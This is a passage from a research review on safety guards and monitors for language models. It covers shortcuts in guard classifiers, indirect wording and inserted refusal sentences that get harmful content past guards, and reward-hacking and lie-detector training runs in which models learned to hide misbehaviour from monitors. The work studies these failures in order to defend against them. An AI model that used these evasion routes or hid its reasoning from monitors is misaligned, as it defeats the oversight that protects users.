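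The weight of each added loss also matters. Wang and colleagues set it in proportion to G/O², where G is how much an input's loss on held-out data improves over a stretch of training and O is how much its overfitting grows. If two inputs improve equally but one overfits twice as much, that one gets a quarter of the weight. On Kinetics, this raised the accuracy of the model with picture and sound to 74.7% with fixed weights and 75.8% with weights updated during training, compared with 72.6% for the picture network. When Vo and colleagues reran the method, however, it did slightly worse than plain joint training on CREMA-D and 1.3 points worse on Kinetics Sounds, though the Kinetics Sounds results varied by about that much between runs.

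### Training with an input missing

Separate training prevents competition entirely, and it produced the best video encoder in the table. However, *Multimodal Classification via Total Correlation Maximization* (2026) points out that separately trained encoders cannot learn from interactions between the inputs. The encoders can learn some of these interactions if they are fine-tuned together afterwards, and in Wei and Hu's experiment this did not undo the gains from separate training.

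Another option is to keep the joint loss but randomly withhold inputs. This method, called modality dropout, works like ordinary dropout but switches off whole inputs instead of single units. *MOSAIC* (2026) traces it to work from 2015.

Wu and colleagues tested a version suited to their connected branches. At random steps, it cut one branch off from information about the current example in the other input. A guided version instead cut off whichever branch was learning more slowly from its own input. One test used paired images of handwritten digits, one grey and one coloured. The colour predicted the digit almost perfectly in training but poorly in testing. A network trained on the grey images alone was right 99.1% of the time, compared with 45.3% for the ordinary two-branch network, 74.1% for the random version and 91.0% for the guided version.

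The remedy made the guided network's grey branch sufficient alone, with an accuracy of 99.2%. But the network averaged that branch's answer with that of the misled colour branch, so the colour branch could override correct answers, and accuracy fell by eight percentage points.

The random version gained 1.3 points on one dataset without such a trap and almost nothing on another. Accuracy on ordinary data is therefore a poor measure of how much a remedy has improved the weaker encoder.

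A model must also handle missing inputs at run time. Qin, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *UniMoCo*, studied models that match queries to answers when either may come with or without an image. They trained an existing model on data in which half the examples had the same combination of text and images. It scored half a point below their own model, UniMoCo, on that combination, but 2.2 and 10.8 points below it on the two rarer ones. A model can thus come to depend on which inputs usually arrive together.

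UniMoCo generates a substitute for a missing image from the text. An added loss trains the model to represent an example the same way whether it receives the substitute or the real image. This loss compares two versions of an example, whereas a per-input loss checks one input's answer against a label. An auxiliary objective like this can still compete with the main one if it is given too much weight. Average accuracy across 36 datasets was 58.0% without the added loss, 59.2% at a weight of 0.2 and 58.5% at 0.4.

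### When one input is wrong

A corrupted input can push the combined answer in the wrong direction, whereas a missing input contributes nothing. *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion* (2026) notes that the usual balancing methods fix under-trained encoders but don't correct how much the model depends on each input during use.

Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, showed the difficulty with a linear model. Suppose a camera and a laser scanner both measure the same quantity z, and the correct output is 10z. The model can take 5z from each sensor, or 9z from the camera and 1z from the scanner. Both models make no errors on clean data, so their training loss is the same. But if the camera's reading is off by 1, the first model's output is off by 5 and the second's by 9. Even an equal split passes on half of the fault, because a weighted sum cannot reject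 a bad reading.

They then tested a car detector that averages features from a camera and a laser scanner. On the easiest category of cars, its average precision, a score that combines missed cars and false detections, was 76.4% with clean inputs. With random noise added to one sensor, the score fell to 47.4% in the worse of the two cases. To reduce this drop, they alternated clean training examples with noisy ones. For each noisy batch, they corrupted each sensor in turn and trained on the case with the higher loss. This raised the score with one noisy sensor to 71.7% and barely lowered the score on clean data. Adding noise to both sensors at once during training raised it only to 61.5%, so it mattered that training always left the model one clean sensor to rely on.

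For harder cars, the repair also lowered the clean score. In the middle category, the clean score fell from 72.7% to 67.1%, while the score with one noisy sensor rose from 41.8% to 62.1%.

Random noise is also much milder than an attack. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) attacked one input at a time, searching for the small change that would do the most damage. The models' task was to identify actions in recordings of people in kitchens, using video frames, motion and sound. The paper compared a jointly trained model with one that averaged the scores of three networks, each trained separately on a different input. As an upper bound, it used models trained on only the two unattacked inputs.

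| Model | No attack | Frames attacked | Motion attacked | Sound attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training, features combined | 30.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Separate training, scores averaged | 27.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Comparison of inputs, trained on attacks | 31.4% | 16.8% | 22.1% | 22.1% |
| Trained without the attacked input | – | 21.9% | 23.8% | 25.6% |

Every network in the averaged system had been trained to work alone, and the two clean inputs contained enough information for 22% to 26% accuracy, but the system scored zero. One manipulated score outweighed the rest, as in the earlier calculation for a sum of two safeguard scores.

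The defence in the third row leaves the encoders unchanged and replaces the way the model combines their outputs. An extra network compares the features of all three inputs and estimates which one, if any, is inconsistent with the rest. The model then gives most weight to a combination that leaves that input out. Yang and colleagues trained this part on attacks and tested it against attackers who knew exactly how it worked.

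The defence worked best when the inputs carried much of the same information. In a driving test with a camera and two kinds of depth map, an attack on the camera reduced the joint model's car-detection score from 93.5% to 14.3%. The defended model scored 85.1% under the same attack, close to the 90.4% of a model that never used the camera. The inputs in the kitchen recordings had less information in common, so the comparison network was less able to identify which one was under attack.

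### Inputs that cannot suffice alone

An encoder is sometimes weak because its input alone does not contain the answer, rather than because of how it was trained. Wang and colleagues mention tasks such as judging whether a soundtrack is in time with the picture. This requires both the sound and the picture, so there is no single-input network to compare with. The information is synergistic, as in the exclusive-or example, so a separate loss for each input cannot help.

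An encoder can also be weak because its input contains little information about the answer. Vo and colleagues measure each encoder's quality during training with a linear probe that does not send gradients back to the encoder, then enlarge the weaker encoder's gradient by up to a factor of two. On CREMA-D, combining this with a method that slows the dominant encoder raised accuracy from 61.6% to 71.5%, compared with 69.1% for slowing alone. The gap between the two encoders shrank to less than a fifth of its former size. On datasets where text reveals a speaker's sentiment much better than sound or video, the weaker encoders barely changed. Vo and colleagues warn that their method cannot distinguish an under-trained encoder from an uninformative input, and would amplify an input that was pure noise.

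Training a separate network on each input helps to show whether an encoder is weak because of joint training or because its input is uninformative. On CREMA-D, the video encoder reached 56.1% when trained alone and 36.6% after joint training, so the input was informative and joint training caused the drop. If the separate network also does poorly, the input may be uninformative, or it may be useful only in combination with another. A model trained on both inputs can show whether the combination helps. A separate network can also do poorly because it is too small or has too little data, so a poor result is weaker evidence than a good one.

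### From encoders to safeguard layers

Wu and colleagues found that a separate loss did not stop one branch from relying on the other, which may be the most useful result for safeguards. For example, if a developer gives a guard the probe's score as an extra input and trains the guard with its own loss, the guard could lower that loss by copying the probe wherever the probe is right. To prevent this, the developer could withhold the score in training or replace it with an average on some cases, as Wu and colleagues did.

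A single layer that reads several inputs may also learn to rely on only one of them. Anthropic's exchange classifier, for example, needs both the prompt and the answer to recognise a disguised request. If the prompt alone were enough to label most of its training examples, the classifier might learn little about answers. Developers could check this by testing the classifier on exchanges where only the answer reveals the harm. They can't predict the result from the experiments with separate encoders, because a language model reads the whole exchange with one network.

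Added losses can still help a pretrained model. Wei and Hu's losses raised the accuracy of a pretrained transformer, the type of network used in language models, from 66.7% to 69.9% on CREMA-D. But enlarging a weak layer's gradient may do little for such models. Vo and colleagues found that Adam, a common training method for transformers, cancels most of the enlargement because it rescales each gradient by its recent size.

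A safeguard stack is easier to defend against an attack on a single layer than a classifier of kitchen actions is, because any layer can veto a request without the stack having to work out which of two disagreeing layers is wrong. But safeguards are more exposed to attacks that affect several layers at once. Kim and Ghosh expect sensors to fail one at a time, since darkness disables a camera but not a laser scanner, and Yang and colleagues left two of the three inputs untouched in every attack. An attacker who rewrites a prompt, however, can change what several layers read, and Karne's indirect wording got many requests past both the model and the guards.

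## How separately trained layers become linked through their data

A guard trained alone, with a loss on its own verdict, still learns from many examples written by language models that already refuse harmful requests. These examples can lead the guard to rely on how a safe model usually behaves, or give it the same blind spots as the model it protects.

### How a refusal comes to count as proof of safety

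The dependence on refusals that Feng and colleagues found in WildGuard comes from its training set, WildGuardMix, where every refusal of a harmful prompt is labeled harmless. Refusals make up half of the set's 21,286 answers to harmful prompts. Of the answers that comply, 8,341 are harmful and 2,294 are harmless. A guard that only checked whether the model had refused would get 89% of all these answers right. On GR-Train, the training set of a guard called GuardReasoner, the same check would get 93% right. So a guard can greatly reduce its training loss before it has learned much about harmful content.

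The labels follow from how researchers made the data. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, sent each prompt to several language models with an added instruction either to refuse or to comply. GPT-4 then labelled every answer for harm and for refusal, and the researchers moved answers that did not match the intended label. This produced many clean refusals and clean examples of compliance. The researchers also added some answers that comply with caveats and warnings, because an early classifier had mislabelled them. An answer that apologises and then helps anyway would count as compliance, so we can't tell from the label counts how many harmful answers contain apologetic wording.

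Feng and colleagues ran the insertion test described earlier on nine guards, each time adding one of three refusal sentences or one of three neutral ones to the start of a harmful answer. For each kind, the table gives the share of answers for which at least one of the three sentences changed the verdict from harmful to harmless. The number after each guard's name is its size in billions of parameters.

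| Guard | Training data | Flipped by a refusal sentence | Flipped by a neutral sentence | Flipped by a refusal sentence after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% | 8.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Undisclosed | 18.1% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Undisclosed | 6.4% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
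| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Undisclosed | 8.9% | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Undisclosed | 6.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2.0 | 5.6% | 5.3% | – |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2.0 | 4.9% | 3.6% | – |

The effect is large in WildGuard, in both versions of GuardReasoner and in the small Llama Guard. In the larger Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, a refusal sentence flips only about two percentage points more verdicts than a neutral one. WildGuard did worse on a second test set, where a refusal sentence at the end of the answer flipped 59% of the verdicts. Feng and colleagues tried the neutral sentences only at the start, so some of those verdicts might have flipped with any sentence added at the end.

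WildGuard responds to the meaning of the sentence and not just to single words. Adding "I cannot fulfill your request" changed its verdict from harmful to harmless for 21.4% of answers, compared with 4.6% for "I cannot" and none for "fulfill your request". WildGuard also judges separately whether an answer is a refusal. In 38% of the cases where a refusal sentence changed the harm verdict, the refusal verdict stayed the same.

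### Guards with more varied safe examples

Refusal sentences had almost no specific effect on the two Nemotron guards, which were trained on Aegis2.0 or data derived from it. For *Aegis2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) first collected answers from an older model that complied with many harmful requests, so they had too few refusals. They then had Google's Gemma-2-27B write 5,200 additional safe answers, about 30% of the prompt-and-answer pairs in the set. Some are direct refusals, while others offer a different kind of help, explain the likely consequences or steer the conversation to a safer topic.

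Feng and colleagues link the low flip rates to this variety. Refusals are still labeled safe in Aegis2.0, so the added data did not remove the association between refusing and the safe label. It may have weakened the shortcut by giving the guard many safe answers that contain no stock apology. But the comparison is only observational, because the guards differ in base model, size and training method as well as in data. Llama Guard 3 8B did nearly as well as the Nemotron guard of the same size, and nobody outside Meta knows what refusals its training set contains.

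Aegis2.0 also has a more direct link to WildGuard. Human annotators labelled whole conversations, and when they marked one as unsafe, a jury of three language models decided whether the answer itself was harmful. Ghosh and colleagues chose the jury's models and prompts by how well the resulting labels correlated with WildGuard's. WildGuard's mistakes could therefore pass into a guard that another company trains separately on different prompts. If the refusal shortcut passed on at all, it was much weaker than in WildGuard, but the test covers only that mistake.

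General-purpose models can make the same error when they act as safety judges. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked eleven models which of two answers was safer when the answers differed only in an added apology. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic version almost every time, Command R tended to choose the other one, and Command R Plus nearly always called a tie. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant attribute the preference for apologies to the fact that models often apologize when they refuse, which makes apologies common in safe answers.

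Newer judges vary just as much. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) put a token refusal before harmful answers without changing anything else. This flipped 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 8.3% of Llama Guard 4's, but under 1% of those from Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. GPT-4o-mini's rate fell to 1.7% with a grading prompt that asked only about usable harmful content. Its first prompt had already warned that a refusal followed by operational detail is unsafe, so the warning alone was not enough. The results show that a guard need not depend on refusals, and that developers have to test each guard for this dependence.

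### Removing the shortcut without retraining

Feng and colleagues repaired seven of the guards by switching off the internal parts that carry the shortcut. They left out the two Nemotron guards, which had little to repair. A language model consists of many attention heads, which move information between tokens, and many neurons. The method keeps the guard's weights fixed and learns an on-off gate for each head and neuron. The gates divide the guard into two complementary parts, which training pulls in different directions:

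loss = 10 × (error of the kept part on correct verdicts) + (error of the removed part on flipped verdicts) + 10 × (size of the removed part)

The part to keep must reproduce the guard's normal verdicts on ordinary refusals and compliant answers, while the part to remove must reproduce the mistakes the guard makes after an added refusal sentence. The last term keeps the part to remove small. Once the gates are set, the researchers permanently delete that part, so the guard takes no more compute to run than before.

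On average, the share of flipped answers fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. WildGuard lost 8.6% of its heads and neurons, and then caught 72% of harmful answers that had no added sentence, up from 67%. The guards still recognised real refusals about as well as before, so recognising a refusal and treating it as proof of safety depend on partly different components. Removing only attention heads left WildGuard's flip rate at 16%. Removing only neurons reduced the flip rate to zero but more than halved the share of harmful answers the guard caught.

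The repair also worked when the refusal sentence came in the middle or at the end of an answer, and on two datasets not used to set the gates. However, the researchers tested it with the same three sentences they had used to find the faulty components, so other wordings might still trigger the shortcut. The initial average of 16.4% also includes flips that any added sentence would cause, so the shortcut accounts for less than that.

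### Recall on the requests a model would answer

A guard's recall is the share of harmful cases that it flags. Developers usually measure it on a whole benchmark, but if the protected model would refuse a request anyway, the guard adds nothing by flagging it. Let a be the share of harmful requests that the model answers, and let r be the guard's recall on those requests alone. If either the model or the guard can stop a request, then

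miss rate of model and guard together = a × (1 − r)

The formula does not include the guard's recall on requests that the model refuses. That recall still matters, because an attack can make the model answer a request it would otherwise refuse, and the guard must then catch it.

Reports on guards often don't separate the requests a guard blocks from those the model refuses on its own. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, placed WildGuard in front of two open models and sent each model harmful requests disguised as code or formal logic. Out of every 100 requests, the guard blocked 28 to 30, and the models refused another 34 to 44. A reader who saw only the total of 62 to 74 would credit the guard with more than twice as many refusals as it made. Even 28 to 30 may overstate what the guard added, because the models might have refused some of those requests anyway.

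In another test, Zhang and colleagues put plainly worded harmful requests into images, which text-only guards don't receive. The model Pixtral-12B gave harmful answers to 60% of these requests with no guard, 59% with one text-only guard and 61% with another. A guard that also reads images cut this to 2%. If the model had refused nearly all the requests on its own, the text-only guards would have appeared to work.

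Karne measured recall separately on the requests that a model answers and those that it refuses, counting a request as answered if the model complied in at least one of eight attempts. Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the 647 harmful requests described earlier when they were worded bluntly, 71 when they were worded directly, and 340 when they were worded indirectly. The study covered seven monitors, including four text guards, two probes, and Latent Guard, which compares the model's activations with their averages on harmful and on harmless prompts. Each monitor's threshold flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts.

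| Monitor | Recall on the 307 indirect requests that the model refuses | Recall on the 340 indirect requests that it answers | Correlation with the model's own misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 0.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 0.3 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 0.1 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 0.5 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 0.5 |
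| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 0.4 |

The last column is calculated from the two recall figures and the identity for joint misses given earlier. The three monitors that read the model's own activations have the highest correlations, although they catch more of the refused requests than any text guard does. Gpt-oss-safeguard is the closest to independent here, but when requests were worded directly, it caught 78% of the ones the model refused and only 39% of the ones it answered.

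For Qwen3Guard, the formula gives a combined miss rate of 0.53 × 0.74, or 39% of the indirect requests. The guard's overall flag rate was 40%, so if its misses had been independent of the model's, the combined miss rate would have been 0.53 × 0.60, or 32%.

Karne's results count against the simpler explanation that the model answers mild requests and the monitors flag severe ones. Karne sorted the requests into eight categories of harm, and in every category the four text guards together had higher recall on the requests the model refused than on those it answered. For 86% of the 344 requests that the model refused in blunt wording but answered in a softer one, two automatic graders both rated at least one answer harmful. A second model, Qwen3-32B, answered more of the indirect requests, 482 of 647. The guards again had lower recall on the requests it answered than on those it refused, except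 for gpt-oss-safeguard, whose recall was about the same on both.

Four of the monitors share a data source. The probes and Latent Guard use prompts from WildGuardMix, which is WildGuard's training set. But Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard come from three other companies and have the same weakness to different degrees, so the weakness does not require a shared dataset.

### Blunt wording inside a guard

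Karne used Qwen3Guard to test whether wording itself affects the verdict. The experiment began with the guard's activations on half of the requests, in blunt and in indirect wording. The average difference between the two gives a direction in which activations move as a request becomes more explicit. Karne then added a multiple of it to the activations for indirect requests from the other half:

new activation = old activation + α × s × e

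Here e is the direction, s is the average size of the shift from indirect to blunt, and α sets the strength.

| What Karne added to the activations | Flagged at α = 0.2 | Flagged at α = 0.5 | Flagged at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift from indirect to blunt harmful requests | 57% | 91% | 100% |
| The same shift without the guard's harm direction | 40% | 57% | 85% |
| Shift from indirect to blunt harmless requests | 47% | 70% | 96% |
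| Random direction of the same size | 28% | 28% | 26% |

Without a shift, the guard flags 26% of these requests. Blunt requests might also look more harmful to the guard, so for the second row Karne removed the direction that best separates harmful from harmless prompts, and much of the effect remains. The third row is stronger evidence because Karne computed that shift from ordinary harmless requests and it works almost as well as the first.

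Before retraining, the guard flagged only 0.4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test set with questions such as how to kill a Python process, so it was not simply flagging any blunt word. The experiment suggests that bluntness helps the guard recognise harmful requests, and that the guard often misses them without it. Karne tested only one guard and notes that removing a single direction may leave other information about harm in the activations.

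### Two monitors with one false-positive budget

If the monitors missed different requests, a developer could recover some of the loss by combining them. Karne tested all 21 pairs of the seven monitors on the 344 requests that get past the model only in softer wording. The best single monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, let through 153 of these. When either monitor could block a request and each used its usual threshold, the best pair let through 108, but it flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. At that false alarm rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone let through 116.

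When each pair had to stay within the same 1% budget as a single monitor, no veto pair beat gpt-oss-safeguard alone, which let through 153. The best pair, WildGuard with gpt-oss-safeguard, let through 163, and giving all seven monitors a veto let through 184. The difference between 153 and 163 is small, especially since gpt-oss-safeguard's verdict changed between repeated runs on 17% to 25% of requests. Karne used the majority verdict from three runs to limit this noise.

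Correlation between the monitors explains only part of the result. If the best pair's misses had been independent, the pair would still have let through 149 requests, compared with the actual 163. Across all 21 pairs, correlation added at most 23 misses out of 344 requests, and for six pairs it added none. Sharing the budget has a larger effect. When Karne tightened thresholds from 1% to 0.5% of harmless prompts, the number of requests let through rose from 162 to 238 for gpt-oss-safeguard and from 177 to 221 for WildGuard. Adding a second monitor helps only if it catches more requests than the first one newly misses at the tighter threshold.

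Selection also partly explains the near-independence. The model already fails on the 344 requests, so they are hard, and the monitors are like the two layers in the earlier example, where an attacker sends only hard cases.

Averaging a probe's score with a guard's worked much better for Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic than averaging did in Karne's study, where only one averaged pair, WildGuard with gpt-oss-safeguard, beat gpt-oss-safeguard alone. That pair let through 133 requests. But Cunningham and colleagues compared their average with the two classifiers in it, and Karne's results look better by that standard. Qwen3Guard alone let through 245 requests and the linear probe 270, while the average of the two let through 225. Averaging beat both members in seven of the 21 pairs, mostly where the two were about equally good. It did badly in every pair that included Llama Guard 3, the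 weakest monitor.

Anthropic's classifiers read the model's answer as well as the prompt, while Karne's monitors read only the prompt. An answer to an indirect request may state openly what the prompt only implied, so Karne's results don't show whether an output guard would have caught the same requests.

### Retraining with both labels in every style

A guard learns to use any feature of a text that is more common under one label than under the other. The strength of this evidence is

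ln (share of harmful examples with the feature / share of harmless examples with the feature)

A feature's correlation with the label is zero when the feature is equally common under both labels. If blunt wording occurs mostly in harmful examples, a layer trained on them will treat blunt wording as evidence of harm and indirect wording as evidence against harm.

Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on different mixtures of examples to see which shortcuts it would learn from each. All the mixtures included the same 450 harmful requests, and Karne kept the other 197 for testing. Gemma answers 105 of these 197 when they are worded indirectly. Karne reset each retrained guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. The figures are averages over three training runs.

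| Training examples | Recall on the 105 answered requests | Indirect harmless prompts flagged | XSTest prompts flagged | Average recall on 24 other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
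| The same, with hard negatives | 91% | about 2% | 8.3% | 44% |
| The same without hard negatives, with harm-word rewrites and a penalty for changed scores | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

Rewriting only the harmful requests nearly closed the gap, but the guard then flagged 16% of indirectly worded harmless prompts. Such wording had appeared in its training data almost only under the unsafe label, so it learned to treat indirectness as a sign of harm. When Karne also rewrote 450 harmless prompts in the same three styles, the false-positive rate on these prompts fell to 1.1%, and recall on the answered requests stayed at 89%.

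The guard still flagged 9.4% of the XSTest prompts, compared with 0.4% before retraining. Training on the original harmful requests raised the rate even more, so the rewrites were not the cause. None of the harmless examples in these mixtures had been chosen for containing words such as "kill", so the guard learned to treat such words as signs of harm.

The usual remedy for such false alarms is to add hard negatives, which are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Karne added 1,350 of them from OR-Bench. The false-alarm rate on XSTest barely improved, and average recall on the other test sets fell back to that of the untouched guard. On requests that use persuasion, such as an appeal to expert authority, recall fell from 36% to 4%. When Karne trained the guard on the same hard negatives and the original harmful requests, without any rewrites, recall on answered requests dropped from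 42% to 4%. Karne argues that because OR-Bench prompts touch on harmful topics in an indirect style and are always labeled safe, the guard learned to discount that style, which persuasive and disguised attacks also use.

For the last mixture in the table, Karne took 450 harmless requests that contain a harm word, rewrote them in all three styles, and added a penalty that grows as the retrained guard's scores on harmless examples move away from the untouched guard's. The rate on XSTest fell to 4.8%, but recall on persuasive requests fell by 13 points. The ordinary harmless rewrites were still necessary. When Karne replaced them with the harm-word rewrites, the guard gave very high scores to many ordinary prompts, and its threshold had to rise so far that recall on answered requests fell to 40%.

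Llama Guard 3 showed the same pattern with larger effects. Adding rewrites under both labels raised its recall on answered requests from 5% to about 90%. It then flagged about 30% of XSTest prompts, and adding the harm-word rewrites and penalty reduced this to 13%.

### Which cases a per-layer loss has to include

Retraining did not require a joint objective. Every mixture used a loss on the guard's own verdict, and the gains came from the choice of examples. A per-layer loss on harmful requests can be written as

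a × (average loss on requests the model answers) + (1 − a) × (average loss on requests it refuses)

As long as the model's refusals hold, only the requests it answers can get past both layers. Gemma answered 60 of Karne's 647 requests in their original wording, so a, the share answered, is 9%. When a guard is trained on such data, 91% of its harmful examples are requests that the model already refuses. Indirect wording raises a to 53%.

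This suggests that when layers are trained separately, each layer's loss has to include enough of the cases that the other layers would let through. It should also include cases that the other layers would catch, because otherwise the layer would have little practice with them and could not take over if another layer failed. Karne kept the blunt and direct versions of each request in the training data alongside the indirect ones.

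Karne's comparison of mixtures supports the first half of the rule fairly well. The guard, the training method and the underlying harmful requests stayed the same across mixtures, and the result held for two guards. The held-out requests included 88 that Gemma refuses when they are worded bluntly but answers when they are worded more softly. Gemma and Qwen3Guard together let through 78% of these before retraining and 6% after it, which directly measures their joint misses. The guard's internal reading of harm also became almost equal for requests the model answers and those it refuses.

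However, Karne included all 450 requests in the training data, in all three wordings, regardless of whether the model answered them. The experiment therefore shows that a guard benefits from training on the kind of wording that gets past the model, but not that developers must run the model to find such cases. Karne also retrained only text guards, so it is unknown whether the same data would help the probes, whose misses are the most closely tied to the model's.

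Feng and colleagues did select examples by failure, building their repair from answers on which a refusal sentence had misled the guard. But they removed components instead of training with a per-layer loss, and they created the failures themselves by adding refusal sentences to existing answers. A model that an attacker has pushed into a half-hearted refusal might word the refusal differently.

Neither study tested the improved guards against an attacker who adapts to them, or in a stack with several other layers. The right training examples for a guard also depend on the model it protects. Qwen3-32B answered 142 more of the indirect requests than Gemma did, so a guard trained only on the requests Gemma answered would not have been trained on many of those Qwen answered.

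## What happens when a model is trained on its monitor's verdicts

A guard trained on a model's refusals adapts to the model, while the model stays as it was. Developers can also do the reverse and train the model on the verdicts of a guard or probe, which then acts as a monitor inside the training process. The simplest way is to subtract the monitor's score from the reward that the model earns for its task:

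reward = task reward − λ × monitor's score

Here λ sets the size of the penalty. As training changes the model, it also changes the text and activations that the monitor reads.

The penalty falls if the model misbehaves less, or if it misbehaves as much as before but no longer produces the evidence that the monitor relies on. The formula does not distinguish between the two, so where misbehaviour helps with the task, the model gets more reward by continuing to misbehave undetected. The monitor can still catch a relapse if behaviour has improved, but if only the evidence has gone, it misses the continuing misbehaviour and no longer works as a layer of protection.

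Training a model on its guard's verdicts can make the model safer while removing the redundancy between them. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20% of harmful requests and its guard misses a tenth of those answers, so 2% of the requests get a harmful answer past both. Suppose training on the guard's verdicts then removes every harmful answer that the guard catches and changes nothing else. The model now answers only 2% of the requests harmfully, but the guard misses all of those answers, so the pair is no safer than before. If developers had reached the same 2% with labels from another source, and the guard still missed a tenth, only 0.2% of the requests would get a harmful answer past both. Even in the first case, the guard would help if an attack undid the model's training.

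Any training of a model on a grader's scores, as OpenAI did for GPT-5, could have this effect if the same grader were later used as the output guard.

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some monitors read it. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, explain why Google DeepMind's safety team wants to preserve this evidence. On a hard task, a model needs the written steps to reach the right answer, so the steps must contain relevant information. On an easy task it doesn't need them, and the reasoning often misrepresents how the model got its answer. Even on hard tasks, people may not be able to understand the steps, though models tend to reason in ordinary language because they learned from human text.

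*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, which means earning reward through shortcuts without doing the task as intended, accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, but solutions with the characteristics of reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

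These two shares are the miss rates of a monitor that flags a hack whenever the reasoning mentions one. The number of missed hacks grew faster still. If the 26% increase applies to the hacks themselves, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and the number unmentioned rose from 11 to 46, about four times as many. The number of mentioned hacks fell only from 89 to 80, so much of the 61% drop probably came from reasoning that still mentioned a hack but used fewer of the telltale words. A developer who counted only those words would have seen a large improvement.

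In a comparable run without visible reasoning to penalise, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but it doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra hacking, which ordinary reward pressure can also produce. Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

OpenAI had produced a similar result on purpose in March 2025. In *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues penalised reasoning that revealed a plan to hack the reward. According to a summary in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025), the reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor. In Google's run, developers created the same pressure by mistake.

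### How accurate a lie detector has to be

Cundy and Gleave, of FAR.AI, studied when training with a lie detector makes a model honest. They built 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicts the background. Their detector was a probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, trained on 5% of the examples. For the rest, simulated raters valued an undetected lie at 2, a truthful answer at 1 and a detected lie at −1. The researchers then trained models on preferences that followed these values.

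If the detector catches a share t of lies, a lie is worth on average

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

The average lie is worth less than the truth whenever t, the share of lies the detector catches, is above one third. A model that lied without regard to the detector would therefore get more reward by being honest, even with a rather poor detector. But one training method, GRPO, produced overwhelmingly deceptive models whenever the detector caught less than about 70% of lies. At 70%, the average lie is worth −0.1.

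The detector's average catch rate on the original examples is misleading because training can change which kinds of lie the model tells. Under GRPO, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. This can favour whatever kinds of lie the detector misses, with an effect similar to that of an attacker who sends only hard cases.

When the detector caught 95% of lies, only 8% of the trained model's answers were lies, but when it caught 57%, the share rose to 93%. DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was much safer. With a detector that caught 82% of lies, 15% of the DPO model's answers were lies, and the rate stayed below 25% for realistic detectors. A DPO model doesn't try out its own answers during training, so it has less opportunity to find lies that the detector misses.

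GRPO also penalises drift from the starting model, which in this experiment favoured honesty. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong drift penalty brought deception close to zero, but with a weak one, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. The penalty mattered much less with a detector that caught about 90% of lies. Cundy and Gleave doubt that frontier developers could use such a strong penalty, since those developers have been weakening it to train reasoning models. They also found more deception when they gave GRPO a more accurate model of the rewards, so better training tools may require better detectors. The largest model they tested had 8 billion parameters, and they saw no clear trend with size.

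The detector was still of some use. Most of the deceptive model's answers scored below the threshold used in training, but many scored well above truthful ones. A lower threshold could have caught those, if the limit on false positives allowed for the extra false alarms. The mostly honest model trained with the 95% detector lied in 8% of its answers, but its scores closely resembled those of truthful answers. This fits the earlier example, in which training removes the failures that a monitor catches and leaves the ones it misses.

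### Probes that stay fixed and probes that follow the model

Using a probe in the training loop adds a difficulty because training can change the activations the probe reads. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares frozen probes with probes that the researchers kept updating. They started from two models that comply with harmful requests: a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusal behaviour removed and an early Mistral model that never had any. The only alignment signal was a loss that pushed the activations for the model's own answers to the harmless side of the probe's boundary. A second term limited changes on ordinary requests.

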